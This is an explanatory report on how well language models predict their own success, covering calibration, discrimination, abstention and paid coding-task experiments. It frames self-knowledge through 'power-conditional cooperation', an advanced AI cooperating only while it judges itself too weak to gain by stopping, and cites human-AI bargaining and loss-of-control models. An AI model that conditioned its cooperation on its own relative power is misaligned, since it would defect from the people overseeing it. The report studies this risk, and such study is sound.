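# What language models know about their own capabilities and relative power

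## What it means for a language model to know its own abilities

A language model knows its own abilities to the extent that its predictions about what it can do match how it performs when tested. Researchers usually check this by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, having it attempt the task, and comparing the stated probability with the result. They also ask models to compare themselves with other AI systems and with people.

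A language model is a program that generates text, and it gets its abilities from examples rather than hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts affect one another. This produces a base model with a broad range of information.

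Post-training then refines the base model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. A model can therefore become good at tasks by practising them as well as by reading about them.

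An agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a web browser or memory, and software that lets it plan and carry out many steps with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the AI model, the program that learned from data, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. The same model can be part of systems with very different abilities.

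Self-knowledge matters because of the worry that an advanced AI model might cooperate only as long as it judges itself too weak to gain by stopping. This is called power-conditional cooperation, and it requires the model to know its own power. A model that misjudges its strength may stop cooperating too early or too late for its own purposes. Biologists study a similar dependence in animal fights. *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate* explains that because fighting carries risks and uses energy, game theory predicts that strong contestants will escalate and weak ones withdraw. An animal needs some estimate of strength to follow that rule.

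### Four kinds of self-knowledge

For a language model, knowing its own abilities can mean at least four things: knowing whether it will succeed at a given task, how good it is overall, how it ranks against others, and how much power it has. A model could do well on any of these and badly on the rest.

A model that can predict its success on single questions does not necessarily have an accurate picture of its overall strengths, even though it could average those predictions. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compares two small versions of Qwen3, a family of language models, with about 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights. The larger version had more accurate confidence on individual questions and was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But when the researchers used each model's confidence to rank its competence across seven areas, the larger version's ranking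 agreed less well with its measured accuracy. With only seven areas, swapping two or three of them can change a rank correlation a good deal.

Ranking oneself against others requires information about them. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) argues that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. The paper uses this to explain why people tend to overrate their own scores on hard tests yet believe that they did worse than everyone else. On easy tests both errors reverse. So if a model overrates its own score, we still know very little about whether it overrates its rank.

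Biologists draw a related distinction between self-assessment and mutual assessment in animal fights, and *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment* describes both strategies. An animal that uses self-assessment keeps fighting until the toll on it reaches some limit, and needs no information about its rival. In mutual assessment, the animal also gathers information about its rival's fighting ability. Biologists have trouble telling the two apart because a weaker animal's retreat can look the same under either strategy. Someone who watched a model give way to a stronger party would likewise have trouble telling whether the model had compared itself with that party.

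### Why ability is only one ingredient of power

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this as the classic definition of "power-over" and contrasts it with "power-to", a capacity to act. This report uses "relative power" in Weber's sense, to mean how likely one party is to get its way against another's resistance. That depends on ability, but also on resources, access and numbers.

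*The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) argues that power is best understood as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Similarly, *On power and empowerment* (Pratto, 2016) holds that power comes from both a party's own capacity and what its surroundings make possible.

What an AI system can do depends partly on its surroundings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world. A model may be able to write a persuasive email, but it cannot send one without access to an email service. If its operator connects one, the model can do more even though its skills haven't changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that computation, money, data and human assistance can all change what a deployed system accomplishes without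 any change to the model's weights. Access can also change during deployment, so a model that judged its position correctly last month may be wrong about it today, even if its view of its own skills is still accurate.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) expresses the distinction mathematically, in a model of bargaining over resources between the human population and the population of AI systems, including copies and variants of the same model. Capability, κ, is how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources. Bargaining power, p, is a separate number between 0 and 1 that affects how the two sides divide the gains from agreement. The quantities δ and γ represent what humans and the AI, respectively, lose if bargaining fails. The AI also depends on people, so its productivity falls to a fraction, θ, of its full level if humans receive less than the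 share that sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure.

An AI in this model could know κ exactly and still misjudge its position because it was wrong about the losses a conflict would cause or how much it relied on human work. Real bargaining between people and AI systems may not resemble the model, but the list of things an AI could be wrong about seems right, and tests of skill cover only one of them.

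### Confidence and how to measure it

Most experiments test the narrowest kind of self-knowledge, which is knowledge of success at a given task. In-advance confidence is the probability of success that a model states before it attempts a task. After-the-fact confidence is the probability it states that an answer or piece of work it has already produced is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) notes that far more research exists on after-the-fact confidence. In-advance confidence is more relevant when a failed attempt has serious consequences, because the model states it before taking the risk.

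In-advance confidence is hard to measure in reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they reply. Such a model may solve a short task when it is only supposed to estimate its chances. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off for their single-step tasks, which meant testing the models without an ability they would normally use.

Researchers can compare a model's predictions with its results in several ways. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. A well-calibrated model solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Overconfidence is the amount by which the average predicted success rate exceeds the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks a model can do from the tasks it cannot. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating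 characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence separates the tasks no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

Suppose two models each solve 5 of 10 tasks. The first predicts an 80% chance of success on every task. The second predicts 90% on the five it solves and 70% on the five it fails. Both models' predictions average 80%, but they solve only 50% of the tasks, so both are overconfident by 30 points. The first model's AUROC is 0.5 because its predictions are the same for solved and failed tasks. The second model's is 1 because it gives every task it solves a higher chance of success than any task it fails.

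Two other common measures complicate the comparison. Expected calibration error is the gap between average confidence and success rate within each group of similarly confident predictions, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better for both. The table adds a model that also solves five tasks and predicts 50% every time.

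| Predictions | Overconfidence | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 90% if solved, 70% if failed | 30 points | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 50% for every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The model with perfect discrimination has the worst calibration error of the three. It gives 70% to tasks that it always fails and 90% to tasks that it always solves, so its errors are 70 and 10 points, which average to 40. The model that gives 50% to every task has no calibration error, but its estimates don't distinguish the tasks it can do from the ones it can't. A model can therefore be "well calibrated" whether or not it can predict which individual tasks it will solve.

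The effect on decisions depends on the threshold for acting. If each model attempts any task to which it gives more than a 50% chance of success, the 80% model and the 90/70 model both attempt all ten and fail five. Perfect discrimination doesn't help the 90/70 model here, because it overestimates its chances on the tasks it will fail, giving them 70%. If the threshold is 75%, the 90/70 model attempts only the five tasks it can solve, while the 80% model still attempts all ten.

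Overplacement is rating oneself too high relative to others, so it needs its own measure, which is the lead one believes one has minus the lead one really has. If a model and the average person each get 3 questions right on a ten-question quiz, and the model guesses that it got 5 and the average person got 6, it has overrated its own score by 2. But it also believes it is one point behind people it is level with, so its overplacement is −1, which is underplacement. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reverses the subtraction, so its overplacement score for the same case would be +1.

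These measures usually rely on self-report, meaning what a model says about itself when asked. A model's choices might reveal something different. Barkan and colleagues raised this as a limitation of their experiments, though they found that stated confidence strongly predicted which tasks the models chose to attempt. This finding offers some reassurance about self-reports in ordinary coding work, but it is weaker evidence about a model that has a reason to misstate its strength.

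### Where self-knowledge could come from

A language model's knowledge of its own abilities could plausibly come from text about AI in its training data, signals inside the model, or records of success and failure in its context.

Text about AI written before a model existed can describe only its predecessors, so a model that judged itself by such text would tend to underrate itself whenever progress had been fast. The text also contains many statements of how sure people are. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from these how people express confidence, but not how often they are right. An experiment by Xu and colleagues on three models released in 2024 fits this argument. The models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than when told to answer as a layman, but their accuracy hardly changed, so their confidence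 seems to have followed the stereotype of each role.

Still, that argument applies best to models that have not been trained to judge themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to express fairly well-calibrated uncertainty in words.

Internal signals are the more interesting possibility. A language model computes a probability for each candidate piece of text before producing one, and a low probability for its chosen answer might be a sign that the answer is wrong. It is unclear how reliable this sign is. The same review of earlier work reports that larger models' probabilities are reasonably well calibrated when the answer options appear in the right format. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), which tested factual knowledge about how things are related, found the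 probabilities consistently overconfident. The best-calibrated signal in that study was whether a model gave the same answer when researchers reworded the question. The format of the question matters a lot in both sets of results, so they conflict less than they appear to.

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Accurate confidence does not prove privileged access, because an observer who knew which topics the model usually got wrong might predict its failures equally well. An internal signal also need not involve anything like introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a case in which a model seems to use a separate circuit to distinguish the people and things it knows about from those it does not, without examining its own internal activity.

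Learning from records requires no inner access. A user or a piece of software can add a model's past attempts and their outcomes to the text the model reads before its next prediction, and any observer could learn from the same list. Records are well suited to correcting the general level of confidence. If the model that gives 80% every time had failed half its tasks, it could use the record to move to 50%. This would remove its overconfidence but leave its AUROC at 0.5, because it would still give every task the same confidence. To improve discrimination, it would have to identify what the failed tasks had in common. Even a long log of programming tasks is poor evidence about power, since nobody was trying to stop the model from succeeding.

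## Training models to predict which questions they will answer correctly

Researchers can also use a record of past successes and failures as training data, adjusting the model's weights until it predicts such outcomes without the record in its context. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using four base models of the same design with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion weights. They measured the models' confidence both before and after answering.

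### Scoring an answer after the fact

The researchers called after-the-fact confidence P(True). They first had the model answer a question, choosing each piece of text at random according to the model's own probabilities. Then they gave it a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". The method needs no extra training. They tested it on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in passages, school mathematics and short computer programs.

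With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed close to 50%. Adding 20 solved examples mainly improved calibration rather than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. If four of the five name Thomas Jefferson and one names James Monroe, the disagreement is a reason to doubt Monroe. Showing several answers worked better for short answers than for programs and worked-out mathematics.

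Among the 52-billion-parameter model's answers, those that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

Models of every size were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that it may be overconfident about them. Either way, self-assessment is harder than judging another model's answers because a model's wrong answers tend to be ones to which it already gave a high probability.

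These were base models, whereas most people use models that have gone through post-training. The researchers briefly checked models that Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless, and found that they were very poorly calibrated. Flattening the models' probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. The reinforcement learning had therefore exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it, though the researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that this kind of adjustment can't fix.

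### Predicting success before answering

In-advance confidence was P(IK), short for the probability that "I know" the answer. Training a model to produce it took four steps:

1. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times.
2. They marked every answer right or wrong.
3. They turned each attempt into a training example consisting of the question, without the answer, and the label "I know" or "I don't know". A question with 20 right answers gave 20 examples with the first label and 10 with the second.
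4. They added a small extra output to the model that produces a single number, and trained the whole model so that this number predicted the labels.

Although each label is all-or-nothing, training pushes P(IK) towards the share of attempts that succeed. For the question with 20 right answers out of 30, training minimises −20 log *p* − 10 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 20/30.

The table gives results for the 52-billion model after training on trivia alone, and after training on every task except school mathematics.

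| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over partly from trivia to unfamiliar tasks, but calibration carried over much less. When predicting missing words, the trivia-trained model had low confidence on nearly every question. Its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. On arithmetic, it distinguished very well between problems it could and couldn't solve, but its confidence was poorly calibrated. Neither the trivia training nor the broader training included school mathematics, so the rise in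 discrimination there from 0.624 to 0.752 shows that broader training helped on an unfamiliar task. However, the model also went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on that task.

Larger models also tended to make better predictions, as measured by both AUROC and calibration. The trend extended to tasks outside the training data, although the researchers tested only the largest model on school mathematics. The four models share a design and training set-up, so size is the likely cause. The comparison doesn't cover models with more than 52 billion weights or models made after 2022.

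P(IK) reflected information in the prompt as well as knowledge stored in the model. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame before the question, though they had not trained the model on questions with articles attached. Both correct and incorrect hints for mathematics problems raised P(IK), but correct hints raised it more.

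The model may partly have just learned which questions are hard for everyone. In a comparison of two 12-billion-parameter models, each was only about 6 points more confident on questions that it alone could answer than on questions that only the other could. Other researchers have since extended P(IK) to coding agents.

### What the trained confidence tracks

A model could learn to predict its accuracy in several ways, some of which would fail on new topics. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested which of these ways models learn by training ten small open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion weights. The questions were multiple-choice and covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The training data left out whole topics, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, was tested on ophthalmology.

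The researchers defined a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then added trainable weights and a simple readout of the model's internal activity, and trained both to predict this accuracy before the model answered. On the test topics, the confidence that models stated in writing before training had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the gain may come from switching from written confidence to the readout.

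A model that has not been trained to judge its own knowledge can misreport what it knows. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly answered a question about a brown, fibrous type of coal, but when researchers asked whether it knew the answer to the same question, it said it did not. Their training made the two replies agree.

More importantly, Yax and colleagues found that the trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed output consistency on more distant ones. Output consistency is how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on one option, whether or not that option is right. It equals 1 − *H*/log *M*, where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the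 probability.

Suppose a model answers three questions with four options each. When it favours an option, it gives that option a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

| Question | The model's answer | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris, at 97% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney, at 97% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Year of an obscure treaty | Four years, at 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |

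If a model's confidence depends on how consistently it gives the same answer, it will be as confident about the capital of Australia as about the capital of France, even though it gets Australia wrong. Asking again doesn't help, because the model will say Sydney instead of Canberra about 97 times in 100. The treaty question gets the lowest confidence, although the model is much more likely to answer it correctly than the Australia question.

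The same thing happened with real questions. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, confidence on unfamiliar medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked a wrong answer, and it never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing. On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication, so the test problems were always similar to ones the model had trained on. On science and medical questions, the arithmetic-trained models' confidence followed consistency instead.

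Yax and colleagues compare the consistency signal to a first-person view because it reflects something about the model's own state. The accuracy signal is more like the view of an outsider who remembers how the model did on similar questions. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to other subjects, while accuracy tracking appeared later and did not carry over. When the researchers moved the readout from the final layers, where the answer probabilities take shape, to the middle of the network, consistency tracking remained but most of the accuracy tracking disappeared. This makes it unlikely that the readout was merely copying the output.

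Consistency is still a useful signal. A model that knows a subject well is usually consistent because it is right. But consistency is misleading when the model has learned something false as firmly as it has learned true things elsewhere. Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors may not be detectable from inside the model. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that consistency alone cannot reveal these errors and that this training did not teach the models a general substitute. The study included no large models, so it did not test whether size helps.

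### When training changes the ability being assessed

With the extra weights from that study in place, a model could predict accuracy but could no longer answer questions. This was acceptable because the aim was to predict how the original model would perform. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model to do both. Before attempting a problem, their models choose whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system.

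The same weights produce the choice and the solution, so training that improves the choice may also change which problems the model can solve. The model may then accurately predict what it could solve before the training rather than what it can solve now.

Simply asking models to choose which problems to attempt did not work well. The researchers gave 490 mathematics problems to models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and every model attempted more problems than it solved. This doesn't quite prove overconfidence, because a model that correctly gave itself a 60% chance on every problem might reasonably attempt them all and would solve only 60%. But some models attempted nearly every problem, so their choices showed almost nothing about which ones they could solve.

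To train the models, the researchers had each one try every training problem five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if any attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three did. After training, they repeated the five attempts and judged each model's choices against its new results. The mathematics standard is generous, because a problem that the model solves on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of counting as solvable (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

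The researchers compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a supplied text, either the correct choice alone or an explanation followed by that choice. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and choice, and receives a reward of +1 for a correct choice or −1 for an incorrect one. It does this 16 times for each problem, and the training procedure compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the model should delegate a problem but does so in only 4 of 16 responses. The average reward is −0.5. After scaling by the spread of the rewards, the 4 correct responses each score about +1.7 and the other 12 about −0.6, so training makes delegation more likely on that problem.

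If all 16 responses make the same choice, the model learns nothing because there is nothing to compare. The untrained Qwen3 models chose to attempt almost every problem, so the researchers first trained them on problems where their choices varied. Without this step, the 8-billion-parameter model still attempted 484 of the 490 test problems after training.

The measure used to score the choices is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two choices. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it made that choice with how often it made that choice on problems that called for it. A perfect score is 1. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, always attempting scores 0.43 and choosing at random at a suitable rate scores 0.47. The table shows the mathematics results, where "ability kept" is accuracy after training as a share of accuracy before.

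| Model | Macro F1 before training | Macro F1, fine-tuned on choices alone | Ability kept | Macro F1, reinforcement learning | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.80 | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.80 | 100.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89.2% | 0.77 | 101.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 84.3% | 0.75 | 100.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.1% | 0.89 | 101.9% |
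| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 100.8% |

Fine-tuning on choices alone ruined the problem-solving ability of four of the six models. As the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way on science questions, its choices increasingly matched the original record of what it could solve, but its accuracy collapsed and its choices matched its current ability less and less. Someone who checked only the original record would have wrongly concluded that the model's self-knowledge was improving. With reinforcement learning, its choices matched both the original record and its current ability more closely over time, and its accuracy held steady.

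Fine-tuning on explanations did less damage, keeping 83% to 91% of ability on average, but it was worse at teaching models which individual problems they could solve. On mathematics, one fine-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model attempted 82.4% of problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a problem were correct, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every one. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of choices were correct.

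Training a separate predictor would avoid the problem because it leaves the solver unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested this on the two smallest Qwen3 models by training a classifier on each model's internal activity. On mathematics, the classifier scored 0.70 and 0.71, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. On science, it scored 0.55 and 0.56, compared with 0.66 and 0.67. So in these tests, the best advance predictions required changing the solver.

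On science questions, sampling five answers from the 4-billion-parameter model and measuring how far they agreed scored 0.75, well above the 0.64 that reinforcement learning reached in the main experiment. This method can't replace confidence estimates made before answering, because it has to produce the answers first. But its higher score suggests that the trained models left a good deal of available information unused.

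### What carried over to new settings

The researchers tested transfer between subjects on the same two small models after reinforcement learning. Models trained on science scored 0.79 and 0.78 on mathematics, nearly as well as those trained on mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model scoring 0.63 and the 4-billion-parameter model only 0.51, about what random choices would get.

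On 722 Python problems, which neither kind of training had covered, the best scores rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The trained models still attempted 83% to 92% of these problems, while a single attempt solved only 57% to 68%. On competition mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model attempted 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest.

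Much of this may come from a sense of which kinds of problem are hard. The mathematics test mixed school exercises with problems from a demanding competition, and a model could do well just by telling these apart. The researchers shuffled each model's choices among problems from the same source, which removes the effect of any knowledge about individual problems, and scores fell by only 3 to 10 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, shuffled choices would still score about 0.70 or more, compared with 0.51 before training, so most of its improvement could have come from recognising the type of problem. The rest seems to reflect finer knowledge, and on the Python problems the models' choices matched their own success rates more closely than they matched an unrelated model's success rates.

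Even coarse self-knowledge was useful. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 69% of the mathematics problems correctly by itself. When it chose 73 problems to delegate to a much larger model, accuracy rose to 80%. Delegating 73 problems at random gave 72%, and sending every problem to the larger model gave 86%.

Larger models did not score higher in this study. Among the Qwen3 models, scores after reinforcement learning fell slightly with size, from 0.80 to 0.75 on mathematics and from 0.67 to 0.57 on science. The two OLMo2 models tied on mathematics, and the smaller one did better on science. Before training, the Qwen3 models were all about equally poor on mathematics. These results aren't good evidence that larger models know themselves less well, because stronger models fail on fewer problems and macro F1 can penalize models heavily when one of the choices is rarely correct. But the study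 did not reproduce the clear improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues found.

### Abstention in frontier models

For the most capable models, the closest public evidence comes from tests of whether they decline to answer factual questions they don't know. These tests measure the model's choice to answer or decline rather than a probability it states. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test that penalises wrong answers, so guessing can lower a model's score. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model fails to answer correctly.

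A model that knows more can score higher even if it is worse at judging what it doesn't know. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong, and declines 10, while another gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong, and declines 45. If we subtract wrong answers from right ones, the first model scores 30 and the second scores 25. But the first gave wrong answers to 30 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of 75%, while the second did so on 15 of 60, or 25%.

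Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, had a profile of this kind. It ranked first on the test's overall index and on accuracy but 15th at avoiding hallucination, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* When Artificial Analysis (2025) released the test, it suggested that the most accurate model, xAI's Grok 4, might owe its lead to its reported 3 trillion weights. Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In a later ranking from Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, had the third-lowest rate at 25%. So size may help a model know more facts without helping it recognise which ones it doesn't know. But a low hallucination rate doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

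Laboratories rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so their documents mostly compare newer models with older ones. Anthropic's documents show generally improving but uneven results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was lower than Mythos 5's by less than the margin of error, and higher than those of all other Claude models.

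In July, Anthropic also reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. These cases differ from the firmly held mistakes that Yax and colleagues describe. If Anthropic's reading is right, a sign of doubt was available, but Opus 5's answers didn't reflect it.

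## Predicting success at coding tasks when failure costs money

Tests of abstention show only whether a model answers or declines. Barkan and colleagues used programming tasks to measure a model's estimate of its chance of success and whether an attempt was worth the risk. They asked models to predict their success on short tasks, offered them simulated paid work on which they could lose money, and asked for a new prediction after every step of a longer repair job.

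### Predictions on single Python tasks

The short tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 problems that each require writing one Python function. A model read a problem and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving it in one attempt. Separately, the researchers had the model write the function and checked whether it worked. The prompt for the estimate warned that failing later would be a very costly mistake but did not mention overconfidence.

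The models were from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

The researchers ranked the models within each family by their average score on four tests of programming and academic knowledge. Each Claude model was less overconfident than the one ranked below it, and AUROC appeared to rise with rank. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend on either measure. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so the Claude family was partly catching up.

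Overconfidence can fall without any improvement in self-knowledge. Suppose one model predicts an 80% success rate and solves 40% of the tasks, while its successor makes the same prediction and solves 55%. Overconfidence drops from 40 points to 25 only because the successor solves more tasks. The rise in AUROC among Claude models is better evidence of improved self-knowledge, because solving more tasks does not automatically raise AUROC.

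### When a contract is worth accepting

In the second experiment, the model acted as a software contractor. In each trial, it received nine offers, one after another, to write a function from the same collection of Python problems. It earned $1 for a correct submission and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

If the model accepted a contract, it had to write the code and then learned whether the code had passed. Earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in its context, along with its running profit. Declined contracts produced no result, so the model could learn only from the ones it accepted.

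If a model's chance of success is *p*, its expected profit from accepting is

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = (2*p* − 1) dollars.

Expected profit is positive when *p* is above 50%. To maximize it, a model should accept a contract with a 70% chance of success, which is worth 40 cents on average, and decline one with a 40% chance, which would lose 20 cents on average. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that if success earns 1 and failure costs λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). A $4 penalty would therefore raise the threshold to 80%.

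Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could do half of them. They collected 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts can form 512 (2⁹) patterns of solvable and unsolvable problems, and the researchers used each pattern once, filling it with randomly chosen problems. They built this set before GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so they later replaced the "solvable" problems that those two models failed and the "unsolvable" ones that those models solved.

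Half the contracts are solvable, so a model that accepts all of them wins $1 half the time and loses $1 half the time, for an expected profit of zero. Declining all of them also earns zero. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered, or $4.50 over the nine.

More generally, let *h* be the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts and *f* the share of unsolvable contracts that it accepts. Its expected profit per contract is (*h* − *f*)/2 dollars. A model gains nothing by declining contracts at random, because that lowers *h* and *f* equally. To profit, it has to decline a larger share of the unsolvable contracts than of the solvable ones.

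A hypothetical model predicts a 90% chance of success on 60% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance on all the rest. Its AUROC is 0.65, well above chance but far from perfect. The table shows what it would earn under different rules.

| Rule | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | All contracts accepted | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
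| Accept above 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Accept above 80% | 60% | 30% | 45% | $0.15 |
| Accept 45% at random | 45% | 45% | 45% | $0 |

Accepting tasks with an estimated chance of success above 50% would be the right rule if the model's estimates were accurate. But even its lower estimate is 70%, so it accepts every task and earns nothing. With a threshold of 80%, it makes money from the same estimates.

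### How GPT 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded to their losses

Over the nine offers, GPT 4.1 became slightly better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, but its average prediction and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not improve at telling them apart, but it became somewhat less overconfident and much choosier. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose.

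Sonnet 3.5's estimates were somewhat useful from the start for telling which contracts it would complete successfully, but it made almost no use of them while it accepted nearly every contract. Once it began to decline the contracts on which it was less confident, the same modest ability to tell likely successes from likely failures became profitable.

GPT 4.1 had plenty of evidence of its failures. A model that accepts the first eight contracts fails four of them on average, and it fails at least two in 247 of the 256 possible patterns of success and failure. GPT 4.1 was also told in its instructions that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. The models that did learn were told this too, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have learned it unprompted.

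Among the other models, profits rose a great deal for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5, though these models again became only slightly better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. More capable models tended to learn more from their results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and several smaller models became worse at telling the contracts apart. After eight contracts, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%.

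The models that learned from their results mostly became more cautious rather than better at telling successes from failures in advance, as one would expect from so short a record. Training on outcomes can improve that ability. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), it raised the AUROC of agents' first predictions, made before they saw the result of any action, from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, depending on the version. The agents got better at recognising which tasks they would solve, but remained no better than chance at telling which attempts at the same task would succeed.

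The choice of contracts limits what the profits show about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved or every model had failed, leaving out 676 problems on which the models differed. A model could therefore have earned the maximum profit by recognising which problems were hard for all the models, without knowing its own particular strengths.

### Whether decisions followed the stated probabilities

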